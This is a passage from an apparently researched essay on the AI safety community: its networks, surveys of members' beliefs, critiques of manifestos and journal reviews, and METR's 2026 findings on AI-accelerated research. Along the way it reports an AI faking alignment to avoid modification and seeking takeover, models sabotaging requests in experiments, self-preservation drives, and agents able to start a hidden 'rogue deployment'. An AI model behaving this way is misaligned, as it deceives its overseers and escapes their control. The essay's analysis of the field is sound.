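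They planned to collect comments for a month and then publish corrected maps, but do not appear to have published them yet. They also want to compare AI safety with another field, perhaps research on making AI more capable or an area of blockchain research with close ties to industry. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether AI safety depends more than other fields on people who move between sectors.

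### The trading zone

The historian of science Peter Galison developed the idea in *Trading Zone* to explain how physicists cooperate. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers each have their own journals and conferences, and they often disagree about what exists and how to prove it. Galison borrowed an answer from anthropologists who study trade between cultures. Two groups can agree on the terms of an exchange even if the goods mean completely different things to them.

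In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison gives the example of swapping a salt shaker for a statuette. One person may see the statuette as a religious object and the other as an ornament, but they need only agree that the swap is acceptable. He calls this "incomplete coordination". Trading partners may also develop a simplified language, which can grow into a full one. Galison asked what theoretical physicists chose to share and what they held back when they built radar with radio engineers during the Second World War.

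In the students' version, institutions trade knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy. For example, a company might let a professor study one of its models and in return gain credibility from having an independent academic as a co-author. Neither has to adopt the other's aims, so the professor may care about a scientific question while the company cares about a product.

A list of authors can't show this arrangement because it records who worked together, not what they exchanged. Three of the four things supposedly traded (money, computing power and legitimacy) do not appear in the data. University and company researchers also often have the same training and publish at the same conferences, so they have little need for a simplified language. Many of the people who connect the sectors have changed jobs, which is closer to migration than to trade. The map also does not contradict the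 claim in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that the groups form one epistemic community, because people can share values and methods while their employers protect their own independence.

### Distance from universities

The universities' central place on the map is surprising because much AI safety research has moved away from them. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Less than a decade earlier, an academic could have trained a language model with a handful of chips. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. David Krueger, the AI professor, said many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees reported having little more access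 than academics.

Universities also seem too slow to people who expect AGI soon. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Some overworked reviewers let ChatGPT do the reviewing, so the wait doesn't guarantee careful scrutiny. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual conferences, they tended to say they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write conference papers, or were too busy.

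According to Transformer, researchers in language processing are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability don't engage properly with mainstream academic venues and tend to "reinvent" existing methods. Reviewers at those venues who knew the earlier work could have pointed it out.

Transformer's account and the map can both be right. A university may be central because its staff write papers with people at many other organizations, even if companies do more of the research. The map includes only papers, so it leaves out teams that mainly write forum posts.

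Many researchers from outside the older network now publish safety papers at conferences. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three machine learning conferences had an identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed some links, but it would have had to miss hundreds to change this conclusion. Transformer's description of a closed circle therefore fits the older core of AI safety better than most people who now publish on the subject.

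### The field as a series of events

A dataset compiled in July 2026 traces the field through events such as publications, grants and the founding of organisations. It contains 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, involving 129 actors and 18 research directions. It can include governments and funders, which a co-authorship map would largely miss because they seldom write papers. Researchers account for 29 per cent of the events since the start of 2024, industry for 26 per cent and government for 24 per cent. Government had no events in the earliest period.

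Foundations and strategy, which include philosophical work on the risks and mathematical theories of ideal agents, fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent. The direction of change is believable, but the 67 per cent represents only six of nine events. The compiler also searched recent years more thoroughly, so a rise in the number of events may partly reflect a better search.

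Anthropic is the best-connected organisation in this dataset, despite its low rank on the Columbia map. The two results are compatible because Anthropic took part in many events across several research directions, which it could do without writing papers with well-connected universities.

The dataset also shows how research can move outside the field when it succeeds. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Papers on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as reinforcement learning from human feedback became a standard way to train commercial chatbots. Many of the people who write them probably don't think of themselves as working on safety. They could be the largest group on a map of the field based on keywords, but most of them would be missing from one based on its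 canon.

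## What members believe and where they disagree

Co-authors can disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, so a map of who writes papers together is weak evidence of what they believe. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts about their beliefs, and the research organisation FAR.AI published the interviews in May 2024.

### Seventeen interviews

McLean chose interviewees who were easy to reach, seeking varied opinions and backgrounds and preferring senior people. All of them accepted to some degree that AI could be an existential risk. The MIRI staff McLean approached were unavailable, so the sample includes nobody from MIRI or with similar views. This is a serious gap because many interviewees criticised MIRI, and the sample lacks some of the community's most pessimistic members.

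The interviews covered five topics: what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, what the community would have done if it had prevented one, which research would help most, and what mistakes the community had made. McLean asked interviewees to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to others. Not every topic came up in every interview, so McLean's counts of how many people held a view are minimums.

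The most common account of catastrophe was a takeover by a misaligned AI. In this account, someone builds a system that is very good at getting things done but whose goals differ slightly from its operator's. It pretends to share the operator's goals so that nobody modifies it. Eventually it works out that it could achieve its goals better if it controlled the world. Seven people accepted this story to some degree and two rejected it, so the number of believers could be anything from 7 to 15.

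Alex Turner, one of the two, said the story assumed that AI would be like a genie that takes wishes too literally, whereas language models usually understand what someone wants from a few words. He thought an AI might take over only if a person told it to. This is a good reply to the fear that AI will misunderstand people, but a weaker one to the fear that it will disobey them, because a model can understand a request and still sabotage it, as some did in Anthropic's 2026 experiments.

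Other interviewees had quite different fears. Daniel Filan imagined an economy that machines run for themselves, with humans confined to something like a wildlife preserve, such as Australia. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at 1 per cent and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5 per cent, because people whose labour is worthless have no guaranteed minimum income. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems in banking and law would fail to follow social rules and that people would then lose trust in those institutions, as in a bank run. Four people expected an outcome too complicated to describe simply.

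These differences affect what people want done. Belrose favoured open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, because it would spread the benefits. Another interviewee considered the misuse of open-source models an existential threat in itself.

The interviewees also had plenty of complaints about their own community:

| Mistake | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theory | 9 |
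| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with outsiders | 6 |
| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government | 3 |

Outside critics make several of the same complaints. The first complaint was mainly about Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so at least half the interviewees were willing to criticise the community's founding texts. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work, saying that researchers at the time had no highly capable models to experiment on, though he too thought the best work was now empirical. Richard Ngo objected to the community's habits of raising large sums, seeking influence in companies and governments, and keeping information secret. He said an outsider can't easily tell these habits from a deliberate pursuit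 of power.

### Four disagreements

The interviews record opinion from around the time of GPT-4. A newer survey, from February 2026, covered attendees of a private summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety. Of these, 59 allowed the organisers to publish their answers.

The median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50. Some of this spread comes from the wording of the question. One person put extinction alone below 10 per cent but thought disempowerment much more likely, and another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

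The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033, with individual dates ranging from 2027 to 2045. Only 22 per cent gave it at least a 50 per cent chance by 2030. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that the alignment researchers it surveyed, about 125 in all, generally did not expect AGI within five years either. Ahmed's description of people who expect utopia or disaster in three to five years therefore seems to fit a minority.

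Summit respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to think catastrophe more likely, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Each answer accounts for only about 6 per cent (0.25²) of the variation in the other, so when someone expects AGI is a poor guide to how likely they think catastrophe is.

AI takeover had also become a somewhat lower priority. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort to go into stopping people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, respondents wanted slightly less effort to go into misaligned AI. The question was about where extra effort should go, so they may still have thought misaligned AI was the greater danger. Advocacy and policy were among the fields they most wanted to expand, while only 15 per cent chose technical safety research.

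A commenter on the results objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them essays in which influential members recommended this change. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter listed five groups the summit might under-represent, including MIRI's circle, supporters of a pause, and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought two or three of the five had been decently represented.

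Members disagree about whether safety researchers should work inside AI companies. Five of McLean's interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had helped to create all three. Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Three interviewees thought the community was too close to the companies. Safety staff may want their employer to reach AGI first, and some have signed contracts that restrict for life what they can say about the company. Jamie Bernardi gave OpenAI some credit because releasing ChatGPT had given the world experience of AI and got politicians interested.

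Many members accept jobs at AI companies as a way to make the companies more careful. In a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median respondent thought it acceptable to work on safety at an AI company. One summit respondent complained that most training fellowships now act as internship schemes for these companies.

**Should anyone try to stop AI development?** Another poll on the forum drew only 39 votes, spread widely across the options. Thirteen per cent wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26 per cent wanted some kind of pause now, and 21 per cent wanted a pause if AI passed a particular threshold. Another 31 per cent preferred other regulation, and 5 per cent wanted faster development.

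People also had different reasons for similar positions. Ben Cottier wanted more time because he doubted that researchers would find a good alignment method quickly. Holly Elmore thought it unacceptable to continue developing AI unless someone could show that it would not cause a disaster. Among opponents of a pause, Belrose argued that it would leave alignment researchers with only weak models to test, cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended, and drive research to places with looser rules. Turner would have liked slower progress but opposed a pause because he thought its supporters were panicking over baseless scenarios.

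### Why AI experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put similar questions to AI experts in general. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10 per cent.

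Few of the respondents worked on safety (9.3 per cent, according to Field), and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. That percentage and the shares for other professions fit a total of 86 respondents, which would mean eight safety researchers. Their average answers are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered the questions about beliefs.

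Respondents rated how far they agreed with nine statements. Those who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to say that people could always turn off a badly behaved system and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to say that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" or "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

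Field grouped the statements, not the people, so the data don't show that experts form two camps. The same correlations would appear if experts were spread along a scale from relaxed to alarmed, with most near the middle. Many respondents seem to be in between. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

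Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on or gaining power. The takeover story depends on this idea, but only 21 per cent knew the term fairly well or well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (The abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) For "scalable oversight", supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, the figures were 23 and 58 per cent.

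The people who knew least about these ideas were the least worried, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

Only 15 per cent of respondents familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the familiar group had only about 20 members, so 15 per cent is about three people. The seven safety researchers' average on this question was so low that none of them can have agreed. If all seven were in the familiar group, three of its other 13 members agreed, or 23 per cent. Leaving out the safety researchers would then shrink the gap from 26 points to 18, which could easily be chance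 in groups this small.

Even a strong link would not show that learning the ideas makes people worry. People who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety, and a fellowship may select people for their concern and then teach them the vocabulary. Similarly, someone who knows what a "Saturn return" is probably believes in astrology more than the average person, but few would conclude that sceptics need to study it. People can also have an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51 per cent of respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence".

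Field ran an experiment that could have separated cause from effect. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of four passages to read. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people remained by then, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also tested just a few minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for months in a reading group.

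### Who the members are

The most recent large survey of any part of the community was of effective altruists, 2,078 of whom responded in 2024. Of these, 68.8 per cent were men and 26.3 per cent women, 75 per cent were white, and the median age was 31. Almost 80 per cent of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 200. A quarter of respondents were vegan, 70 per cent placed themselves on the political left, and 4.5 per cent placed themselves on the right.

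LessWrong's 2023 survey had 558 respondents. They were similar to the effective altruists in age and race but even more likely to be men, and only about 15 per cent identified as women. A quarter chose "libertarian" as the label that best described their politics, compared with 7 per cent of the effective altruists. Only 28 per cent definitely considered themselves effective altruists, and 37 per cent said they were not.

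Both surveys relied on volunteer respondents, and neither was limited to people who work on AI. They show that two of the groups behind AI safety recruit from a narrow part of the population. But they also show that rationalists aren't necessarily effective altruists and may not share the movement's politics.

### Does the community reproduce its own outlook?

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has argued that a single outlook dominates AI safety among effective altruists. People who share it see AGI as imminent and as the centre of everything else, and ask how an AI takeover would happen more than whether it would. The writer, who was relying on impressions from several years in the field, thinks this outlook reinforces itself in four steps:

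1. AI safety attracts people who already find the danger vivid and urgent.
2. As they become senior, they decide which research matters.
3. Funders give grants to work that fits those priorities.
4. Newcomers adopt the outlook of the people who hire, fund and teach them, and the process starts again.

Small preferences can compound in such a process because each step multiplies the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people who look into AI safety come away alarmed. If 20 per cent of the alarmed and 2 per cent of the others join, alarmed members outnumber the rest by 10 to 1. If the alarmed are then one and a half times as likely to get a grant, the ratio among grant-holders is 15 to 1. Most of the imbalance in this example comes from who joins, since funders who favoured neither group would still leave it at 10 to 1.

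Some members have also noticed pressure after joining. MacAskill has written that he felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of AI risk, and worried that his views would have been very different had he been around different people. Four of McLean's interviewees similarly complained of too little independent thought. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, thought that many people defer to others without realising it.

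Commenters on the forum disputed how uniform the outlook is. A newcomer had encountered two prominent views, that superintelligence will kill everyone and that AGI will be very disruptive whether or not it kills everyone. The writer replied that these were variations on one outlook, and that people often move between them but rarely leave it. Another commenter said that people in the wider field mostly describe catastrophe as likely enough to work on, rather than almost certain, and also worry about inequality, war, pandemics and climate change. The writer agreed and limited the claim to effective altruists who work on AI safety.

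The summit survey gives each side some support. If the process produced close agreement, leaders should show it, because they have been through every step, but their estimates of the risk ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. They differed much less about dates. When asked when AGI would have an even chance of arriving, the middle half gave dates between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the dates for full automation of human work ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is a harder target, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, but these probably don't explain the whole difference.

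The two groups also differ about the danger. According to McLean, the median machine learning researcher gave human-level AI a 5 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, a fifth of the summit's median for extinction or disempowerment. We would expect the leaders' figure to be higher if people who think the risk is small mostly choose other work. The difference is much weaker evidence that grants or senior colleagues contribute to it later, because selection at entry could produce it alone.

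## What manifestos and journal articles take for granted

Surveys and interviews record what people say when a researcher asks them. Two other studies use published texts to try to identify what the writers assume without arguing for it. This avoids low response rates, but the researchers have to decide what a text implies without the writer there to object.

### Three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts about AI, each representing a camp with its own sociotechnical imaginary, or shared vision of the future. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) represents people who fear extinction, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents accelerationists, and the 2022 research philosophy of DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded, represents critics of AI's present harms.

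They asked the same questions of each text: what future society looks like, who wins and loses, whether AI continues earlier progress or breaks with it, and how much people can still do to change its course. These are their answers in brief:

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Extinction, unless governments halt work on superintelligence | Endless growth and abundance, perhaps reaching other planets | Technology that serves marginalised communities, which may also reject it |
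| The social order | Everyone loses, and AI companies don't take the danger seriously | Entrepreneurs and free markets benefit everyone, and regulators get in the way | Communities share control of research and receive payment for their part in it |
| Science and technology | Capable of great progress, but AI would take over from human scientists | The solution to every material problem | Never neutral, with a value that depends on who uses it and how |
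| Human agency | Governments can act together, but only if they act soon | Entrepreneurs can act if the state lets them | Communities can organise, resist and refuse |

MIRI and Andreessen both expect AI to transform the world but disagree about whether people would survive it. DAIR is more concerned with who decides what gets built, so the camps don't fall on a single scale from fear to enthusiasm.

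Some of Oldenburg and Papyshev's readings are doubtful, however. They call DAIR's perspective the only one centred on refusal, the idea that not building something can be a principled choice. But MIRI's main proposal is not to build superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it would be safe. Oldenburg and Papyshev also write that, in MIRI's account, governments or companies that controlled a superintelligence would briefly gain immense power. MIRI's researchers deny that anyone would control a superintelligence, and compare building one to setting off a bomb that kills its maker along with everyone else.

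### Is the future predetermined?

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main conclusion is that all three texts are deterministic, presenting AI's course as already fixed. In their reading, MIRI expects doom, Andreessen expects prosperity through markets, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality. Oldenburg and Papyshev think such beliefs make politicians consider too few policies.

MIRI's text is the hardest to fit into this account. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. They don't treat the outcome as fixed, since their estimate depends on what governments do, and the last part of the text argues that people can still avert the catastrophe. MIRI proposes that governments create an "off switch" by keeping track of advanced chips, restricting the most advanced work to a few monitored sites and agreeing on how to order a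 shutdown.

DAIR rejects determinism and describes itself as rooted in the belief that "AI is not inevitable, its harms are preventable". The research philosophy on its website consists of seven principles for working with communities, such as paying participants and building lasting relationships, and none of them is a forecast. Oldenburg and Papyshev also claim that each camp thinks only immediate and decisive action can change AI's course, but that doesn't fit DAIR, which puts long relationships ahead of deadlines.

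Andreessen comes closer to determinism. He writes that the "upward spiral" of technology and markets never ends, and that a properly free market guarantees high employment no matter how advanced technology becomes. But he also wants people to speed up technology deliberately, which would be pointless if it were bound to advance anyway. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch's remark that the future is "open, not predetermined".

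Oldenburg and Papyshev know that all three texts were written to change something. They claim, more carefully, that each presents the future as fixed *unless* people adopt its remedy. But that is true of most warnings. A doctor who says that a wound will become infected unless someone cleans it is not a determinist. The part of their paper on determinism also quotes only the phrase "off-switch" from the three texts, while the parts on the other three dimensions quote whole sentences, so readers can't see which passages led to the conclusion.

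There is better evidence that MIRI accepts very few solutions. Its researchers say that oversight by the United States and a few allies would not be enough, that waiting to see what happens would probably be fatal, and that even a well-funded crash programme of alignment research would probably fail. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report by MIRI's governance researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways the world could go, including one in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects. They consider all but one of these, an off switch and a halt, unacceptably risky.

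Even that recommendation is less all-or-nothing than Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, that an off switch would not itself shut down all AI development but would let governments impose strict limits if they later decided to. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using current AI systems that are safe.

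Oldenburg and Papyshev also find deterministic thinking in the AI policies of the European Union, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China. They count the EU's AI Act as deterministic because it sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and a 2023 US executive order because it set a threshold based on computing power. Used this broadly, "deterministic" describes almost any rule made before an accident happens, so applying it to MIRI, Andreessen or DAIR reveals little about them in particular.

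### Learning from results

Their alternative is "pragmatic" governance, in which governments would try policies on a small scale, record how AI systems affect people, let the public help judge the results, and revise the rules.

They raise the objection that nobody can revise a policy after extinction. They answer that the American nuclear regulator has updated its rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island while also modelling rare disasters. Then they concede that nuclear accidents have left people alive to learn from them, and call the question unresolved. But the case for their approach depends on resolving it. If, for illustration, the chance of a disaster that nobody could recover from were 1 per cent each year, the chance of getting through 20 years without one would be 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there were no danger. Twenty good years would therefore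 favour "no danger" by only about 1.2 to 1, and a government that judged AI by its results so far would have learned very little about the danger.

A pragmatist could still learn from smaller failures if a large one would resemble them. Someone who tests whether models deceive their users or escape their restrictions is doing what Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend, even if fear of extinction motivates the test.

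### What one text can show

One text is enough to show that someone in a camp holds a view, but not how common the view is.

MIRI does not represent everyone who fears extinction. The leaders surveyed at the 2026 summit gave a median probability of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment, far below MIRI's 90, and many of McLean's interviewees criticised MIRI. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), a sympathetic blog post by Bayesian Investor, strongly supports building an off switch but partly disagrees with a long halt.

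The three texts also have different purposes. MIRI's staff wrote theirs to persuade policymakers of a danger, Andreessen to rally supporters, and DAIR's staff to explain how they treat the people they study. DAIR may say less about superintelligence partly because a research code is an odd place to discuss it. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of document from each camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev mention a study by Bakiner that did this with 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act. With that many texts, a researcher can count how often an assumption occurs and ask a second person to check the coding.

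Oldenburg and Papyshev say they offer a snapshot, not a full survey of opinion. That is a reasonable limit, but they draw a conclusion about three "dominant narratives" from one example of each.

### Eighty-one journal articles

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) used a much larger sample. They reviewed academic articles on existential risk from AI to find out what makes these futures seem plausible to the people who write about them.

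On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for articles that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI" or "uncontrollable" AI. They found 233 records, 188 after removing duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts.

At least two of the three researchers read each article and filled in a coding sheet. They recorded how the article defined AI and risk, how it treated time and probability, and which material, economic and political conditions it discussed. They also looked for dramatic language and subjects the writers left out.

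Many articles measured AI against people, often with the Turing test, games such as chess and Go, or benchmarks. In others, AI becomes dangerous once it is conscious or self-aware. According to one, AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues object that such writers usually assume machines will become conscious without explaining how. They also found AGI so poorly defined that they call it more a mindset than a theory.

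Calculations of probabilities and dates were very common. Several articles cited a survey of experts that put the chance of human-level AI by 2061 at 50%, and one article argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The reviewers thought such figures made a guess look objective and its author look like an expert.

Almost no article discussed who owns AI, where the chips and data centres come from, or what the companies want. One exception was by Leggett, who compared an uncontrollable AI to corporate capitalism, a system that already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal. Another was by Beth Singler, the anthropologist who studied LessWrong.

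These findings would be more convincing with numbers. Bareis and colleagues write that "a considerable proportion" of the articles relied on mental states such as consciousness, and cite nine of the 81 (11 per cent) as examples. The true proportion may be much higher, but they don't report it, or say how often two readers of the same article agreed.

The claim that politics is missing also needs qualifying. Among the articles the reviewers cite as using the expert survey, three cover AI governance and the policymaking process, the democratic governance of AI, and scientists' attitudes to policy, respectively. The reviewers could reply that writing about how to regulate AI is different from asking who profits from it, but then the articles would be missing political economy, not politics as a whole.

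### What the databases leave out

Bareis and colleagues knew that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, but they chose publications indexed in Scopus because they expected peer-reviewed arguments to be more careful. Although that would be a sensible way to find the best work in many sciences, much of this field's influential work is in preprints and on the forums. Weak arguments in Scopus are therefore poor evidence about the arguments that persuade people to work on AI safety.

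MIRI's researchers, for example, apply the idea of instrumental convergence to any highly capable AI that pursues a goal, even one with no more desires or emotions than a chess program. Showing that machines will never be conscious would therefore not refute their argument.

The search probably also made the literature look less political than it is. The reviewers would have found an article about who controls data centres only if it used a phrase like "existential risk", and they would still have dropped it unless existential risk was its main subject. They admit that critics of the idea seem to publish elsewhere.

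They also went beyond the databases to discuss a book and an essay that MIRI published itself. The book is a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. The review says both men believed that advanced AI depends less on hardware than on some unforeseen idea, but Hanson was arguing against Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden leap.

### Testing the heuristic

The review ends with a heuristic, a checklist of questions meant to help officials and academics recognise problematic claims about existential risk. A fair way to test it is to apply it to two texts that reach opposite conclusions:

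| Question, shortened | MIRI | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
| Do games or benchmarks serve as evidence of progress? | Yes, chess and Go | No |
| Do writers describe machines in human terms? | Sometimes, with a warning against doing so | Yes ("making sand think") |
| Does the case need machine consciousness? | No | No |
| Is growth supposed to feed on itself? | Yes, through AI that improves AI | Yes, through intelligence and energy |
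| Is the outcome given a probability? | Yes, above 90 per cent | No |
| Are material and political conditions discussed? | Some, such as chips and international rivalry | Markets and energy, but hardly who owns AI |
| Does the writer gain from attention to AI? | Yes, MIRI raises money to prevent this danger | Yes, he invests in technology |

The questions are useful, and they apply to promises as well as warnings. But the checklist has no criteria for which answers should make a claim less plausible, or by how much. Both texts describe runaway growth and come from people with something to gain, yet one predicts extinction and the other abundance, so a reader would still have to examine the arguments.

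The question about benchmarks could even mislead. The reviewers are right to warn that success at a game does not show that a machine can run a company. But finding out whether AI is improving requires measuring it somehow, and someone who treated every measurement as a warning sign could never learn that AI was improving.

Bareis and colleagues make an important mistake about where Andreessen stands. They list him among people who come from the longtermist movement, and write that the ties between him, Thiel and the US vice-president, JD Vance, helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But in his manifesto, Andreessen puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for what he calls a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. He also calls deaths caused by slowing AI "a form of murder". Oldenburg and Papyshev correctly treat him as an opponent of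 MIRI.

Andreessen and MIRI both believe in AI's power but have different agendas. The error is in the review's introduction and doesn't affect the coding of the 81 articles, but it could lead officials to mistake a lobbyist against safety rules for a supporter of them.

### The charge of speculation in 2026

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are less like plausible dangers than "wishful worries", a phrase they borrow for problems it would be nice to have. They say nobody can prove or disprove the scenarios. Their search ended in September 2024, so they can't be blamed for missing later evidence, but they didn't publish their advice to policymakers until January 2026.

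One idea they treated as speculative is that AI could speed up its own development. In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published an assessment of whether this was happening at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

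If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would add about a quarter of the old pace, which is still considerable.

This was a claim that evidence could have counted against, and some people in the field expected it to. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

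The result also weakens an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad that Bareis and colleagues cite with approval. Thorstad argued against an intelligence explosion partly because hardware was improving more slowly and research was becoming less productive. At Anthropic, research has become more productive, and METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that forecast.

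An intelligence explosion requires more than METR found. A company that doubles its pace once and then holds it steady makes two years of progress every year, whereas in an explosion each improvement would make the next one come sooner. People also still direct the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI contributed mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

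METR found separate evidence about loss of control. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without people knowing. That is far from a takeover, but it concerns existing systems. Together with the sabotage in Anthropic's July experiments, this finding makes "AI might act against its operators" a testable claim.

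The claim that AI can accelerate AI research is no longer speculative, but the prediction that this will end in extinction remains an extrapolation. MIRI's researchers themselves say that nobody can test a theory of how a superintelligence would behave without building one. The articles that expect machines to become conscious and then turn on people are also still speculative, because nothing METR found supports them.

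### Criticisms that don't depend on what AI can do

Calling the danger a "wishful worry" makes a claim about AI's abilities, and that claim gets weaker as the abilities grow. So does the recommendation to shift attention from worst cases to the present. If the worst case is likely enough, officials should take it seriously, however dramatic the language used to describe it.

The reviewers' warning about benchmarks holds whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. METR accepts it, noting that the index behind its estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement. It also gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey to argue that its risks were low.

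Their question about ownership has become more important as AI has improved. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons may be good, but a company preparing to sell shares still decided how much the public could learn about the technology. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to their models.

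Bareis and colleagues found that the existential-risk literature hardly discusses such arrangements. Writers who expect extinction have as much reason to study them as those who don't, because the owners of the data centres and the test results will largely determine whether anyone notices the danger in time.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's best practical point is about people whom AI has already harmed. They cite research showing that few incidents lead to compensation, and that most compensation comes under older laws, such as those on intellectual property. They want people to have a clear way to complain and obtain redress. Someone who loses a job or a home because of a faulty system needs this regardless of whether or when superintelligence arrives.

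## How warnings of extinction reached the press and governments

Few officials are likely to have read the journal articles that Bareis and colleagues reviewed. The idea that AI could cause human extinction became front-page news in 2023, when two non-profits in the AI safety community each gathered signatures for a public statement.

### The two statements

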